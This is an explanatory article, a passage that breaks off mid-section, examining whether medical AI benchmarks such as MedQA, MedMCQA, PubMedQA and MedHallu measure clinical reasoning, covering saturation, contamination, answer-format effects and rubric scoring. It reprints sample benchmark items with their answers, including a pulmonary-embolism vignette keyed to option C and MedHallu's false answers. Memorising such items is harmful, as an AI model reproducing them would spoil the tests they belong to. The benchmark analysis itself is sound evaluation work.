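# Do medical AI benchmarks measure clinical reasoning? From exam questions to tests of diagnosis, evidence and prognosis

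## What is clinical reasoning, and what have medical AI benchmarks tested?

Clinical reasoning means gathering and weighing information about a patient over time to reach and revise a diagnosis, a plan and a prognosis (a forecast of how the illness will go). Medical schools and licensing bodies test it partly with written questions. Researchers now give the same kind of questions to large language models (LLMs), AI systems that train on text and answer in text. The best models answer about 95% of US licensing questions correctly. How well this score measures clinical reasoning depends on what the questions contain and how much of a doctor's thinking they require.

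The usual instrument for such comparisons is a benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most medical benchmarks began as exams. An invented patient, a woman of 62 with breathlessness and a swollen calf, might appear in one like this:

> A 62-year-old woman comes to the physician because of shortness of breath that began suddenly two days ago. She had a knee replacement ten days ago. Her pulse is 112/min, respirations are 24/min and oxygen saturation is 91%. Her lungs are clear. Her left calf is swollen and tender. A chest X-ray shows no abnormality. Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?
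>
> (A) Pneumonia (B) Heart failure (C) Pulmonary embolism (D) Heart attack (E) Panic attack

The answer is C, a blood clot that has travelled from a leg vein to the lungs. A short written case like this, prepared for an exam or study, is called a vignette.

Multiple-choice benchmarks are scored by accuracy, the share of questions for which the model chooses the right option. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) gave a model one line of instruction, up to five sample questions with their answers, and then the question itself, followed by the word "Answer". They took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Current models usually write out some reasoning first, so a program has to find the chosen letter in the text. In early runs for *Medmarks*,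 a comparison of 61 models, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) noticed that models lost marks for correct answers in an unexpected format, so they wrote a grading program that accepts the letter, the text of the option, or both.

### Four sets of questions

Most of the field's exam scores come from four datasets. The best known is MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). They gathered 12,723 English questions from US licensing exams and mock tests that were freely available online, along with larger sets in Chinese, and set aside 1,273 of the English questions for testing. For copyright reasons they deleted one wrong option at random from each English question, so the usual version has four options instead of five. In a sample of 100 questions, 98 described a patient and two asked for an isolated fact. Some questions take more than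 one step. One describes a man with a wasted forearm, weak reflexes in the arm and a stiff leg on the same side, and the options are gene variants and a viral infection. The candidate has to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a degenerative disease of the motor nerves, without being told the diagnosis, and then recall which gene is associated with it.

*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger than MedQA, and its questions are much shorter. It contains 193,155 four-option questions in 21 subjects, taken from India's entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests for those exams. The average question is about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, compared with 117 in MedQA. A typical question is a single line, such as which of four ultrasound findings in pregnancy is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes. The dataset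 excludes all questions that depend on an image or a table. It uses real exam papers for testing and mock papers for training, because exams tend to repeat questions. The answers to the official test set are not public, so researchers often report scores on the development set instead.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can answer a research question from a study's abstract, and involves no patients to diagnose. The questions come from research articles whose titles are questions, for instance whether statins before heart bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) afterwards. The model receives the abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe. Two trainee doctors labelled 1,000 questions, 500 of which form the test. Only one of them could read the conclusion. When their answers differed, they discussed the question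 and dropped it if they still disagreed. In a sample of 200 questions, nearly all required reasoning about quantities, most often comparing two groups. Guessing scores higher here than on other benchmarks, because "yes" is the right answer 55.2% of the time.

The fourth set comes from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a broader benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its 15,908 four-option questions, which students collected from free online sources, cover 57 subjects, from law to physics. Medical researchers use six of these subjects, which together have 1,089 test questions: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. The professional medicine questions are practice items for the US licensing exam, so they are similar to those in MedQA.

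### How MedQA became the standard measure

When MedQA appeared, the best system scored 36.7% on the English test, barely ahead of a keyword search through textbooks at 36.1%. The record had risen to 50.3% by late 2022. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) then reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, a Google model, above the exam's passing mark of about 60%. Part of the gain came from having the model answer each question eleven times and keeping the most common answer. The paper also combined the four exam-style sets with three collections of consumers' health questions into a benchmark called MultiMedQA, which later teams also used to report their results.

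MedQA scores then rose quickly. Google's next medical model reached 86.5%, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). Six months later, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) described prompting methods that took GPT-4, a general model with no special medical training, past 90% for the first time. Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, cite 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview. They call MedQA the field's de facto benchmark and observe that people often treat a gain on it as progress in medical AI generally, but in their analysis MedQA scores correlated only moderately with results from clinical studies.

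Scores have changed little since then. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports 95.84% for GPT-5. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models in September 2026, and Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna shared the best score, 94.7%. It did not include Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, but neither would probably have scored much higher, because so little room for improvement remains. A score of 94.7% leaves 68 wrong answers out of 1,273, with a statistical margin of more than one percentage point either way. The four leading models could not be told apart. Even Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, scored 91.9%, higher than GPT-4 did in 2023 without the special prompting. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that it still separates weak models from strong ones but no longer ranks the strong ones.

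| | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system when the dataset appeared | 36.7% (2020) | 47% (2022) | 68.1% (2019) |
| Flan-PaLM, 2022 | 67.6% | 57.6% | 79.0% |
| Med-PaLM 2, 2023 | 86.5% | 72.3% | 75.0% |
| Best of fourteen models, September 2026 | 94.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% |
| Human reference score | 87% | 90% | 78% |

Nananukul and Kejriwal label all three human scores "expert", but the scores represent different kinds of people. The figure of about 87% now used as the expert score on MedQA is the one Hendrycks and colleagues give for a US licensing candidate at the 95th percentile. The 90% for MedMCQA is the average of the top candidates in the Indian exams, according to Pal and colleagues. These candidates are excellent exam-takers but not necessarily experienced doctors. The 78% for PubMedQA is the score of a single annotator who worked without seeing the conclusions.

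PubMedQA scores have hardly risen since 2022, perhaps as much because of the test as the models. Singhal and colleagues suspected a built-in ceiling because the human score was so low. That seems plausible, since the answer key draws on the researchers' conclusions, and the results in an abstract do not always settle the question. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) measured GPT-6 Sol at 78.2%, level with the single human annotator. The model answered "maybe" on only about a quarter of the questions where that was correct. On MedMCQA, the best score in the table is still six points below those of the top candidates. Warner and colleagues' description of the MultiMedQA suite as mostly saturated therefore fits MedQA best. It also fits the medical part of MMLU, where GPT-5 scored above 91% in every subject.

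### The same woman in a clinic

Now suppose the woman sees a family doctor, who has no written summary of her case and no answer options to choose from. She says she has been tired since the weekend and gets out of breath on the stairs, and she wonders whether it is her age. She does not mention her calf because she assumes a sore leg is normal after a knee operation. She had the operation at another hospital, whose letter is among the several hundred pages of her medical record. The record also lists twenty years of smoking, mild heart failure, a blood pressure tablet that can make the ankles swell, poor kidney function and a bleeding stomach ulcer last spring.

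The doctor first has to reduce the story to the few features that matter clinically, a step medical educators call problem representation. A good representation is "a woman of 62, ten days after knee surgery, with sudden breathlessness and one swollen leg". The exam item contained more or less that description. With this patient, the doctor can form it only by asking when the breathlessness started, finding the letter and looking at both legs.

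The doctor uses the representation to generate a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the findings, ordered by likelihood or danger. A lung clot belongs near the top, partly because it can kill. Worsening heart failure, a chest infection and lung disease from smoking stay on the list for now.

The doctor must then choose which tests to order. A common blood test for clots, the D-dimer, also rises after surgery, so a positive result would be weak evidence of a clot in this patient. A CT scan with injected dye would come close to confirming or ruling out a clot, but the dye can harm weak kidneys. An ultrasound of the leg is harmless but less conclusive.

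A test result should change the doctor's beliefs by the right amount. Suppose, using invented figures, that this woman has a 40% chance of a lung clot, and that a leg ultrasound finds a clot in half of people with a lung clot and in nobody without one. Among 100 women like her, the scan would be clear in 20 of the 40 with a lung clot and in all 60 without one. A clear scan therefore lowers her chance of a lung clot from 40% to 25% (20 in 80), but ruling out a lung clot would be a mistake.

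Two further parts of the work, management and prognosis, concern what happens next. Management is choosing what to do. Blood thinners treat the clot, but this patient had a bleeding ulcer in the spring and has a fresh surgical wound. Prognosis is predicting what will happen to her. The doctor needs to estimate whether she is safe at home tonight and how likely another clot is once treatment stops.

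*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes diagnosis as a loop of abduction, deduction and induction. Abduction goes from findings to possible explanations, as when a swollen calf and breathlessness suggest a clot. Deduction goes from an explanation to what else should be true. If the patient has heart failure, for example, both legs should be swollen and the lungs should crackle. A doctor can check for those signs or order the test that best separates the possible diagnoses. Induction, in the paper's sense, combines the evidence to pick the most probable diagnosis. If the evidence fits none of the candidates, the doctor returns to abduction. In the exam version of the case, the answer options supply most of the possible explanations, and the question's author has already chosen the tests and provided the results, so the test-taker still has to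 reason, but only through the last part of the loop.

### Definitions, and Miller's pyramid

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that medical educators have no agreed definition of clinical reasoning. Jiang and colleagues' working definition is a process in which someone combines and updates information from different times and sources, uses it to form, revise and justify a picture of the patient's problem, and reaches defensible decisions about further tests and treatment. They follow other educators in separating management from diagnosis, since a patient often has one correct diagnosis and several reasonable plans.

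The definition is deliberately narrow. It covers reasoning from documents, especially long health records in which a later entry may correct an earlier one, as when a scan disproves last month's diagnosis. It excludes conversations with patients, such as the one in which the woman finally mentions her leg, and it doesn't mention prognosis. Other researchers define clinical reasoning differently, so two benchmarks can both be labeled "clinical reasoning" and have very little content in common.

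In 1990 the American medical educator George Miller sorted tests of doctors into four levels, which he pictured as a pyramid. At the base, a candidate *knows* facts and can state, for example, that surgery raises the risk of clots. At the second level, she *knows how* to apply that fact to a case on paper. At the third, she *shows how* by questioning and examining an actor who plays the patient while an examiner watches. The top level is what she *does* with real patients on an ordinary working day, which assessors can judge only from the work itself.

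Written questions test the lower two levels of the pyramid. The one-line items in MedMCQA mostly test the lowest level, while a MedQA vignette, like the exam version of the woman with the swollen calf, tests the second. PubMedQA does not fit the pyramid well because it tests the reading of research. The lack of written questions above the second level matters less for human candidates, because licensing boards also rely on the years candidates have spent under supervision on hospital wards. A model has had no such training. To test a model at the third level, researchers have to build a simulation, such as a patient the model must question or a record system in which it must place orders. Kim and Yoon list several early attempts. The fourth level requires real patients, so no fixed set of questions can test it.

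## Do exam questions test only recall, and what does a high score leave out?

Most MedMCQA questions test only recall, a common criticism of exam benchmarks, but most MedQA questions require the test-taker to combine several findings. A more important limitation is that the question's author has already done much of the doctor's work.

### What an exam question gives away

The exam version of the woman with the swollen calf contains about ten findings, and nearly all of them matter. The clear lungs and normal chest X-ray count against heart failure and pneumonia. A practised test-taker can even guess that the recent knee replacement is relevant because the question's author chose to mention it. In the clinic, nobody has singled out the operation for the doctor. Occasionally an exam question provides too little information. Ren and colleagues found MedQA questions that refer to an image the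 dataset does not contain.

The answer options also help. Someone who would not have thought of a lung clot can still recognise it as the best fit, or reach it by eliminating the other four options. *MediQAl*, a benchmark of French medical exam questions, provides some evidence for this effect. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, models scored 3.9 percentage points lower on reasoning questions than on questions about factual understanding. On open-ended questions, the gap was 7.5 points. For models trained to reason at length, the gap was 2.2 points in multiple choice and 7.3 points in the open-ended format. The two formats use different questions and different marking, so the missing options may not fully explain the wider gap.

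The order of the answer options can also affect a model's score, even though it has no medical meaning. Warner and colleagues ran almost all the multiple-choice benchmarks in Medmarks three times, shuffling the options in two of the runs. On M-ARC, a small set of questions designed to catch models that rely on familiar patterns, Grok 4's best and worst scores were 11 points apart. When the team repeated the test without shuffling, the gap was 2 points. Scores for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each varied by 5 points with shuffling, and by 3 and 2 points respectively without it.

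The same team compared two versions of MedBullets, a set of questions in the style of the later US licensing exams. Adding a fifth option and shuffling the order could lower scores considerably, especially for smaller models. Part of the drop occurs because guessing succeeds less often with five options, but a model that reliably identified the right answer would score the same on both versions.

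### Removing the right answer

Every MedQA and MedMCQA question has a right answer among its options. A test-taker who can rule out all but one diagnosis can choose the one left without judging how well it explains the findings. A doctor can't rely on elimination in this way, because the patient's disease may be one that nobody has considered yet.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how much models depend on this guarantee. They sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 usable questions. For the woman with the swollen calf, "pulmonary embolism" would disappear, and the test-taker would have to reject pneumonia, heart failure, a heart attack and a panic attack confidently enough to choose the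 new option. Six models answered both versions of each question, writing out their reasoning first.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are not reasoning models, and they lost between 26 and 37 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues argue that the clinical reasoning is the same in both versions, so a model that truly reasons should score the same on both. They take the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar answer patterns.

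This argument is weakened by the fact that no humans took the altered questions, because people also find such questions harder. *Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a theoretical analysis, reaches that conclusion and notes that virtually all published experiments found the same. Klapproth (2025), in *Which role play distractors in multiple-choice items*, compared three versions of a test with 128 students. The option "None of the above" made the test harder without significantly changing its reliability, and the added difficulty is not evidence that the students had stopped reasoning.

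We would need to know how many marks doctors lose on the same 68 questions to interpret the models' losses. Llama's fall of 38 points is probably larger than a competent doctor's would be, but DeepSeek-R1's fall of 9 points, with a margin of error from about 3 to 19, may not be. The study dates from spring 2025, and all six models are now old. But more reasoning alone may not solve the problem. When Warner and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, scores improved on almost every benchmark in Medmarks, but not on a set of questions whose right answer is "none of the above".

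### Questions the model has seen before

A model's training data may also contain the test questions or their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. MedQA is particularly exposed because both its questions and the dataset itself are freely available online. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) found test questions from two harder benchmarks in the training set for the medical model MedReason, and test questions from PubMedQA in the training set for another, m1. They removed the overlapping questions and retrained the models before comparing them.

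That remedy works only when the training data are public. Outsiders cannot search the data behind the leading commercial models, so they cannot tell how much contamination adds to a MedQA score of 95%. Removing exact copies would not be enough either, because exams reuse material. Training on a question about a different patient with the same findings and answer can help a model almost as much as training on the original.

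The altered questions of Bedi and colleagues do not rule out memorization either, because a model that remembered the original answer could notice that it was missing and choose "None of the other answers". Writing new questions is a more direct solution. *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate, with six leading models taking part in a round-robin. New questions can still resemble old ones, even if they are not exact copies.

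### How many questions need reasoning?

Thapa and colleagues mainly wanted to separate questions that need reasoning from those that need mostly knowledge. They started with MedXpertQA, a set of 2,450 difficult exam-style questions, most with ten options, which experts had already labelled as one or the other. They used these labels to train PubMedBERT, a small language model, as a classifier, then applied it to other widely used benchmarks. Of 12,609 questions in total, it classed only 32.8% as reasoning-heavy.

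That figure depends on which benchmarks went into the total. MedMCQA alone supplies a third of the questions, and the shares vary widely from one benchmark to another.

| Benchmark | Questions | Reasoning-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| MedBullets (four options) | 308 | 97.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 68.3% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 65.4% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 8.5% |
| PubMedQA | 1,000 | 4.2% |

The classifier agreed with the original labels on 81% of 100 MedXpertQA questions held out from its training, half of each kind. A medical expert who labelled the same questions independently agreed with those labels on 79%, so even people find the two kinds hard to separate. On 100 questions from the other benchmarks, the classifier agreed with an expert on 85%. However, a rule based only on word count matched the original labels on 72% of the MedXpertQA questions. Long questions often do need more reasoning, but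 the classifier may label some MedQA questions as reasoning simply because their vignettes are long.

The PubMedQA figure looks wrong, since nearly all the questions that Jin and colleagues sampled required reasoning about quantities. The classifier was trained on exam questions and probably missed this other kind of reasoning. Its results for MedQA and MedMCQA are more believable because they fit the questions in those datasets. "Only recall" therefore fairly describes most of MedMCQA, but not MedQA.

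*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) gives a good example of an exam question that needs several inferences. A 22-year-old man has swollen lips and a swollen tongue after a football hit him in the face. He has had similar symptoms before and has no rash. Repeated swelling after a minor injury, without a rash, suggests hereditary angioedema, an inherited lack of a protein that controls swelling. The best option on the list is donated plasma, which contains the missing protein. Llama 3.3 70B chose the more obvious treatment, epinephrine (adrenaline), which is the standard drug for a severe allergic reaction. To answer correctly, a test-taker has to infer a disease that the question never names (abduction, in Ren and colleagues' terms) and then work out its treatment (deduction).

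Merenda and colleagues sorted 150 questions by hand by the reasoning they require, placing 50 in the same category as the swollen tongue question. Most of the 77 models they tested did badly across the whole study, and on the sorted questions only OpenAI's o3 scored above 50% in three of the categories. These scores are weak evidence about exam questions in general, because the questions came from a collection that excludes any question that at least half of an earlier group of models could answer. Every model struggled with the induction category, but all 50 of its questions came from PubMedQA, so the difficulty may come from that dataset's yes, no or maybe format.

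Other evidence suggests that models at least sometimes reason on exam questions. For *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* (Liévin, Hother and colleagues, 2022), experts read the steps that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote before answering. They found that it could often understand the question, recall the relevant knowledge and reason with it. Written steps do not prove how a model reached its answer, but a system that only looked up facts would be unlikely to write them.

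Models score lower on the reasoning-heavy questions. In Thapa and colleagues' tests, o4-mini scored 77.0% on knowledge-heavy questions and 68.9% on reasoning-heavy ones, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75.3% and 64.3%. Part of the difference comes from the mix of benchmarks. MedXpertQA, which is difficult throughout, provides 40% of the reasoning-heavy questions but only 9% of the knowledge-heavy ones. Even on MedXpertQA's knowledge-heavy questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 37.5%, compared with 93.2% on MedQA's.

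Thapa and colleagues also tested whether models could recover from a wrong answer. They began each model's response with a wrong answer and an expression of doubt, then let the model continue. The score of MedReason-8B, a small medical model, fell from 50.4% to 24.4% across the benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than 4 points, and o4-mini barely changed (74.4% to 74.3%). Recovering from a wrong first impression is part of clinical reasoning, so this result favours the stronger models, although the questions still supplied all the facts they needed.

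Exam-format questions can also be hard. The 61 models in Medmarks averaged 78% on MedQA but only about 24% on MedXpertQA. The best models' near-perfect MedQA scores therefore reflect that exam's relatively low difficulty as well as the help that the format provides.

### Textbook knowledge and patient records

If MedQA measured what doctors do with patient records, two models with the same MedQA score should handle records about equally well. *Didactic knowledge or Clinical Cases?* (September 2026) provides a test of this. Fan, Wang and colleagues trained versions of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on different kinds of medical text. One version of each model received only general medical knowledge, such as textbook passages and questions without a patient, another received only patient cases, and three received mixtures. All versions received the same amount of text.

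Fan and colleagues took their cases from exam vignettes and from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised hospital stays. They also used MIMIC-III to build ClinicalBench, a benchmark with five tasks: predicting the responsible hospital service, the main diagnosis, the medicines at discharge, where the patient goes next, and the discharge instructions. For each task, the model is given only the information available at that stage of the stay, so a prediction made at admission cannot use the discharge letter.

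| Qwen2.5-7B version | MedQA | Main diagnosis | Destination after discharge | Discharge medicines (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.4% | 72% | 15% | 19.4 |
| General knowledge only | 56.3% | 76% | 26% | 16.2 |
| Patient cases only | 56.4% | 83% | 52% | 30.2 |

The F1 score in the last column rises when a model lists more of the right medicines and fewer wrong ones. On MedQA, the two trained versions score almost the same. On ClinicalBench, the version trained on cases is twice as accurate at predicting the patient's destination and nearly twice as good at predicting medicines, while the version trained on general knowledge predicts medicines slightly worse than before training. The two Llama versions were also close on MedQA, about one point apart, but they scored 55% and 72% on the main diagnosis. Fan and colleagues call this pattern a "knowing-doing gap".

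Some of the gap comes from practice. The clinical training data and ClinicalBench come from the same database and use the same staged format, so the case-trained versions had already worked with records from that hospital. A benchmark from a different hospital would show how much of the advantage carries over. Without this practice, Qwen's official version, which its developer had trained to follow instructions, scored 43% on the patient's destination, compared with 26% for the version trained on general knowledge. The general-knowledge version's low score on this task is therefore probably not due only to weaker medical ability. The accuracy figures are all whole percentages, which would fit about 100 cases per task, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

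Even with these reservations, the study shows that a MedQA score can miss large differences in how models perform on records. It doesn't show that knowledge is unimportant, since Fan and colleagues attributed about 70% of the errors on the multiple-choice questions to missing knowledge, whichever text they had used for training.

### From guideline questions to laboratory reports

The studies discussed so far used small or outdated models. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two medical products. Its benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, has 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels.

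| Level | Items | What the model receives | Form of answer | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A question that names the guideline | One option | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardized scenarios | 852 | A short case with a clear question and the facts needed | Free text | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real laboratory reports | 365 | A complete report with limited background and no stated problem | Free text | 0.182–0.447 |

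At the first level, the score is the share of correct answers, and the best and worst systems were only seven questions apart. At the other two levels, the score is the share of points earned on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that doctors wrote for each case. Each medical claim in the rubric cites a passage in a guideline or another approved source. An answer with any of the listed safety errors gets no points for that item. An LLM judge, a model that marks other models' answers, checks whether the answer meets each criterion.

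Zhao and colleagues also divided the work on laboratory reports into six stages. The ten systems averaged 0.770 for identifying the relevant information, such as an abnormal liver value, and 0.392 for calculations, such as combining several results into a risk score. They averaged 0.165 for matching the findings to the right medical evidence, 0.366 for applying that evidence to the patient, and 0.160 for recommending what to do next. They averaged 0.955 for avoiding the listed safety errors. The systems usually noticed what was abnormal but often did not provide the evidence or recommendations that the doctors had specified.

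Zhao and colleagues say that task difficulty alone cannot explain the differences in scores, because the levels also differ in format, rubric and the information supplied. The fall from 0.98 to below 0.45 therefore doesn't show how much reasoning the models lack. A multiple-choice answer needs only the correct letter for full marks, whereas a free-text answer has to mention every point on a doctor's list. If harder reasoning were the only difference between the second and third levels, all ten systems should have scored lower on the laboratory reports. Eight did, but GLM-5.3 scored about the same on both, and OpenEvidence, a medical system that the team used through its website, improved from 0.363 to 0.447.

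The score for matching evidence was low because an answer had to state the relevant rule and name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A system could use the right rule, reach the right conclusion and still lose the points. This probably happened often, since every system scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it. The prompt's wording may also have lowered the score for recommendations, because a system asked only to interpret a case may not plan the next visit. Doctors can also disagree about the best next step, and a sensible suggestion that is missing from the rubric earns nothing.

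Longer answers also scored higher. Zhao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max a sample of the cases three times, asking once each for a concise, an ordinary and a detailed interpretation. The score rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. This is much too small to explain the fall between the first level and the others, but large enough to affect rankings. On the standardized scenarios, adjusting for length swapped the systems in second and fourth place, which had been only 0.011 apart. It did not change the order on the laboratory reports.

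The automated marking seems less of a problem. On 1,296 judgments about answers to the laboratory reports, the automated judge agreed with the majority of three doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another. However, no doctors took the test, so we can't tell whether the best system, which scored 0.447, is worse than a doctor. A busy specialist who wrote three correct lines about a laboratory report might also score poorly on a rubric that rewards completeness and named sources.

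### Hospital records and other clinical text

MR-Bench, which Ren and colleagues built from 1,000 hospital admissions, avoids some of these problems because it keeps the multiple-choice format. Each question has eight options, and more than one can be correct. In one task, the model is given a patient's diagnoses, procedures, history and part of the medication list, and must choose the missing medicines. Many of the wrong options are drugs that interact dangerously with a correct one. In the other task, the model must choose the procedures the patient underwent. GPT-5 had the best average, 64.1%, with 54.4% on medicines and 73.8% on procedures. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly better on medicines, at 55.0%.

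MR-Bench has no free text to mark, so neither answer length nor an LLM judge can explain these scores. But choosing a correct set from eight options is harder than choosing one answer from four, so a direct comparison with MedQA would be unfair. The answer key is also debatable, because it records what one hospital's doctors did and another medicine is often just as reasonable. The model is also given the diagnoses, so MR-Bench tests the choice of treatment more than diagnostic reasoning.

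Comparing models with their own medical versions is more informative. MedGemma-4B, Google's medical version of the small general model Gemma 3 4B, averaged 51.6% on eight existing benchmarks, compared with 44.0% for the general model. On MR-Bench, it scored 26.9% and the general model 37.1%. Both models had the same questions and marking, so differences in these can't explain why the order changed. All the medical versions of Llama that Ren and colleagues tested improved on both kinds of benchmark, so this reversal is not universal. Still, medical training that raises exam scores does not reliably help with hospital records.

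BRIDGE, a benchmark from researchers at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, covers a much wider range of clinical text. According to Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026), the researchers tested 95 models on material from health records, case reports and consultations with patients. The best model scored 44.8%, although it had scored as high as 92 on medical exams. The tasks are in nine languages and include extracting information and assigning billing codes as well as diagnosis and prognosis. A model could therefore lose many points through errors that matter to a hospital that wants to use it but aren't failures of clinical reasoning, such as choosing the wrong billing code or misreading an abbreviation in a language it handles poorly.

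In the broadest comparison, *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 medical benchmarks. They classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as mixtures. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. The review concludes that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

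The word "insufficient" is well supported, but the size of the gap means little. Gong and colleagues reported the published scores for each benchmark without pooling them, because the measures were too different. The 69.67% for MedAgentBench is the share of tasks that a model completed in a simulated record system. The 60% for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, comes from marking free-text answers against doctors' criteria. Neither figure is on the same scale as the percentage of correct multiple-choice answers on an exam, and the scores also come from different models. The literature search ended in August 2025, so the review does not cover the models of 2026.

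Changing the type of task can also change which model ranks highest. In Medmarks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the benchmarks with checkable answers, most of them multiple-choice, but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones. GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to first. One of the judges for most of the open-ended benchmarks was GPT-5 mini, from the same company as GPT-5.2, so part of that rise could be due to biased scoring.

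A fairer test would keep the task and the marking the same and change only how the model receives the information. Gong and colleagues cite a comparison that comes closer to this, in which models' diagnostic accuracy was 82% when they read a complete vignette and 62.7% when they received the information over several turns of conversation with a patient.

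## What does MedHallu measure?

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recognise hallucinations, the fluent, plausible statements that models sometimes produce but that are false or unsupported. The model receives a medical question and one proposed answer, and replies 1 if the answer is hallucinated or 0 if it is factual. One example asks for the main cause of type 1 diabetes and proposes a viral infection of the pancreas. The correct reply is 1, because the main cause is the immune system destroying the cells that make insulin.

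MedHallu therefore measures how well a model spots false answers, which may differ from how often it produces them. (The similarly named MedHalu, from Agarwal, Jin and colleagues (2026), contains hallucinated answers to real patients' health questions.)

### Writing the false answers

The 10,000 questions about research abstracts come from PubMedQA. Experts labelled 1,000 of them, and an automated process produced the other 9,000. The true answer to each question is the study's own conclusion. Models wrote and checked the false answers, with very little human involvement.

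Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, generated the wrong answers. It received the question, the abstract and the true answer, and had to produce a similar answer containing one of four kinds of error. The model selected the kind of error itself because this worked better than assigning one.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the question | 76% | Asked whether vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, the answer explains what vitamin C does in the body |
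| Incomplete information | 12% | Asked how penicillin treats strep throat, the answer is that it kills bacteria |
| Wrong mechanism | 11% | Aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels |
| Fabricated evidence | 0.5% | Invented trials report a 99.7% success rate for knee surgery |

The vitamin C and penicillin answers are true but don't properly answer their questions, so MedHallu uses the word "hallucinated" broadly. Invented trials and statistics, which could easily mislead a doctor, account for only 49 of the 10,000 items.

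Three models (GPT-4o mini, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B) then filtered the false answers. Each model was given the question with the true and false answers, but not the abstract, and was asked to pick the more accurate answer. According to one passage of the paper, a majority had to choose the false answer, but the difficulty labels fit the paper's other description, in which fooling one model was enough. A false answer is "easy" if it fooled one model, "medium" if it fooled two and "hard" if it fooled all three. About 36% are hard. Fooling one model is a weak requirement, since at least one of three models guessing independently at random would pick the false answer seven times out of eight.

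A second check removed false answers that meant the same as the true one. It used a language model trained to score whether one statement follows from another (natural language inference, or NLI). For a false answer H and a true answer G, the score is:

> E(H, G) = min(NLI(H → G), NLI(G → H))

The pipeline kept H only if E was below 0.75. Two statements that each follow from the other mean the same thing, so the check rejects H only when both directions score at least 0.75. Suppose G is "penicillin kills the bacteria that cause strep throat by breaking down their cell walls" and H is "penicillin kills bacteria". H follows from G (a score of perhaps 0.95), but G does not follow from H (perhaps 0.10). E is the lower score, 0.10, so H passes even though it is true, because the check tests only whether the two answers differ in meaning.

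If an answer failed either check, a tool called TextGrad had GPT-4o mini criticise it, for instance by pointing out wording that made it easy to spot as false, and used the criticism to guide a revision. After five failed attempts, the pipeline kept the candidate most similar to the true answer and labelled it easy. This fallback could let in answers that are not wrong, because a candidate rejected because it meant the same as the true answer would also be among the most similar to it.

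Pandit and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the difference in length between the true and false answers, but in all three examples in the appendix the false answer is much shorter. In one, the true answer has 54 words and the false one has 14. A model could use length or style to spot the false answers.

The same example concerns amblyopia (lazy eye). The false answer is that the visual loss is permanent unless treated in childhood, which is close to what medical students have traditionally learned. The study found, however, that some older people regained sight in the weak eye after losing it in the good one. Without the abstract, a model trained on sound medical sources could reasonably classify the "hallucinated" answer as factual.

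### What an F1 score of 0.625 means

GPT-4o, the best model in the study, had an F1 score of 0.625 on the hard answers when it was not given the abstracts. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and recall, the share of hallucinated answers that the model flags.

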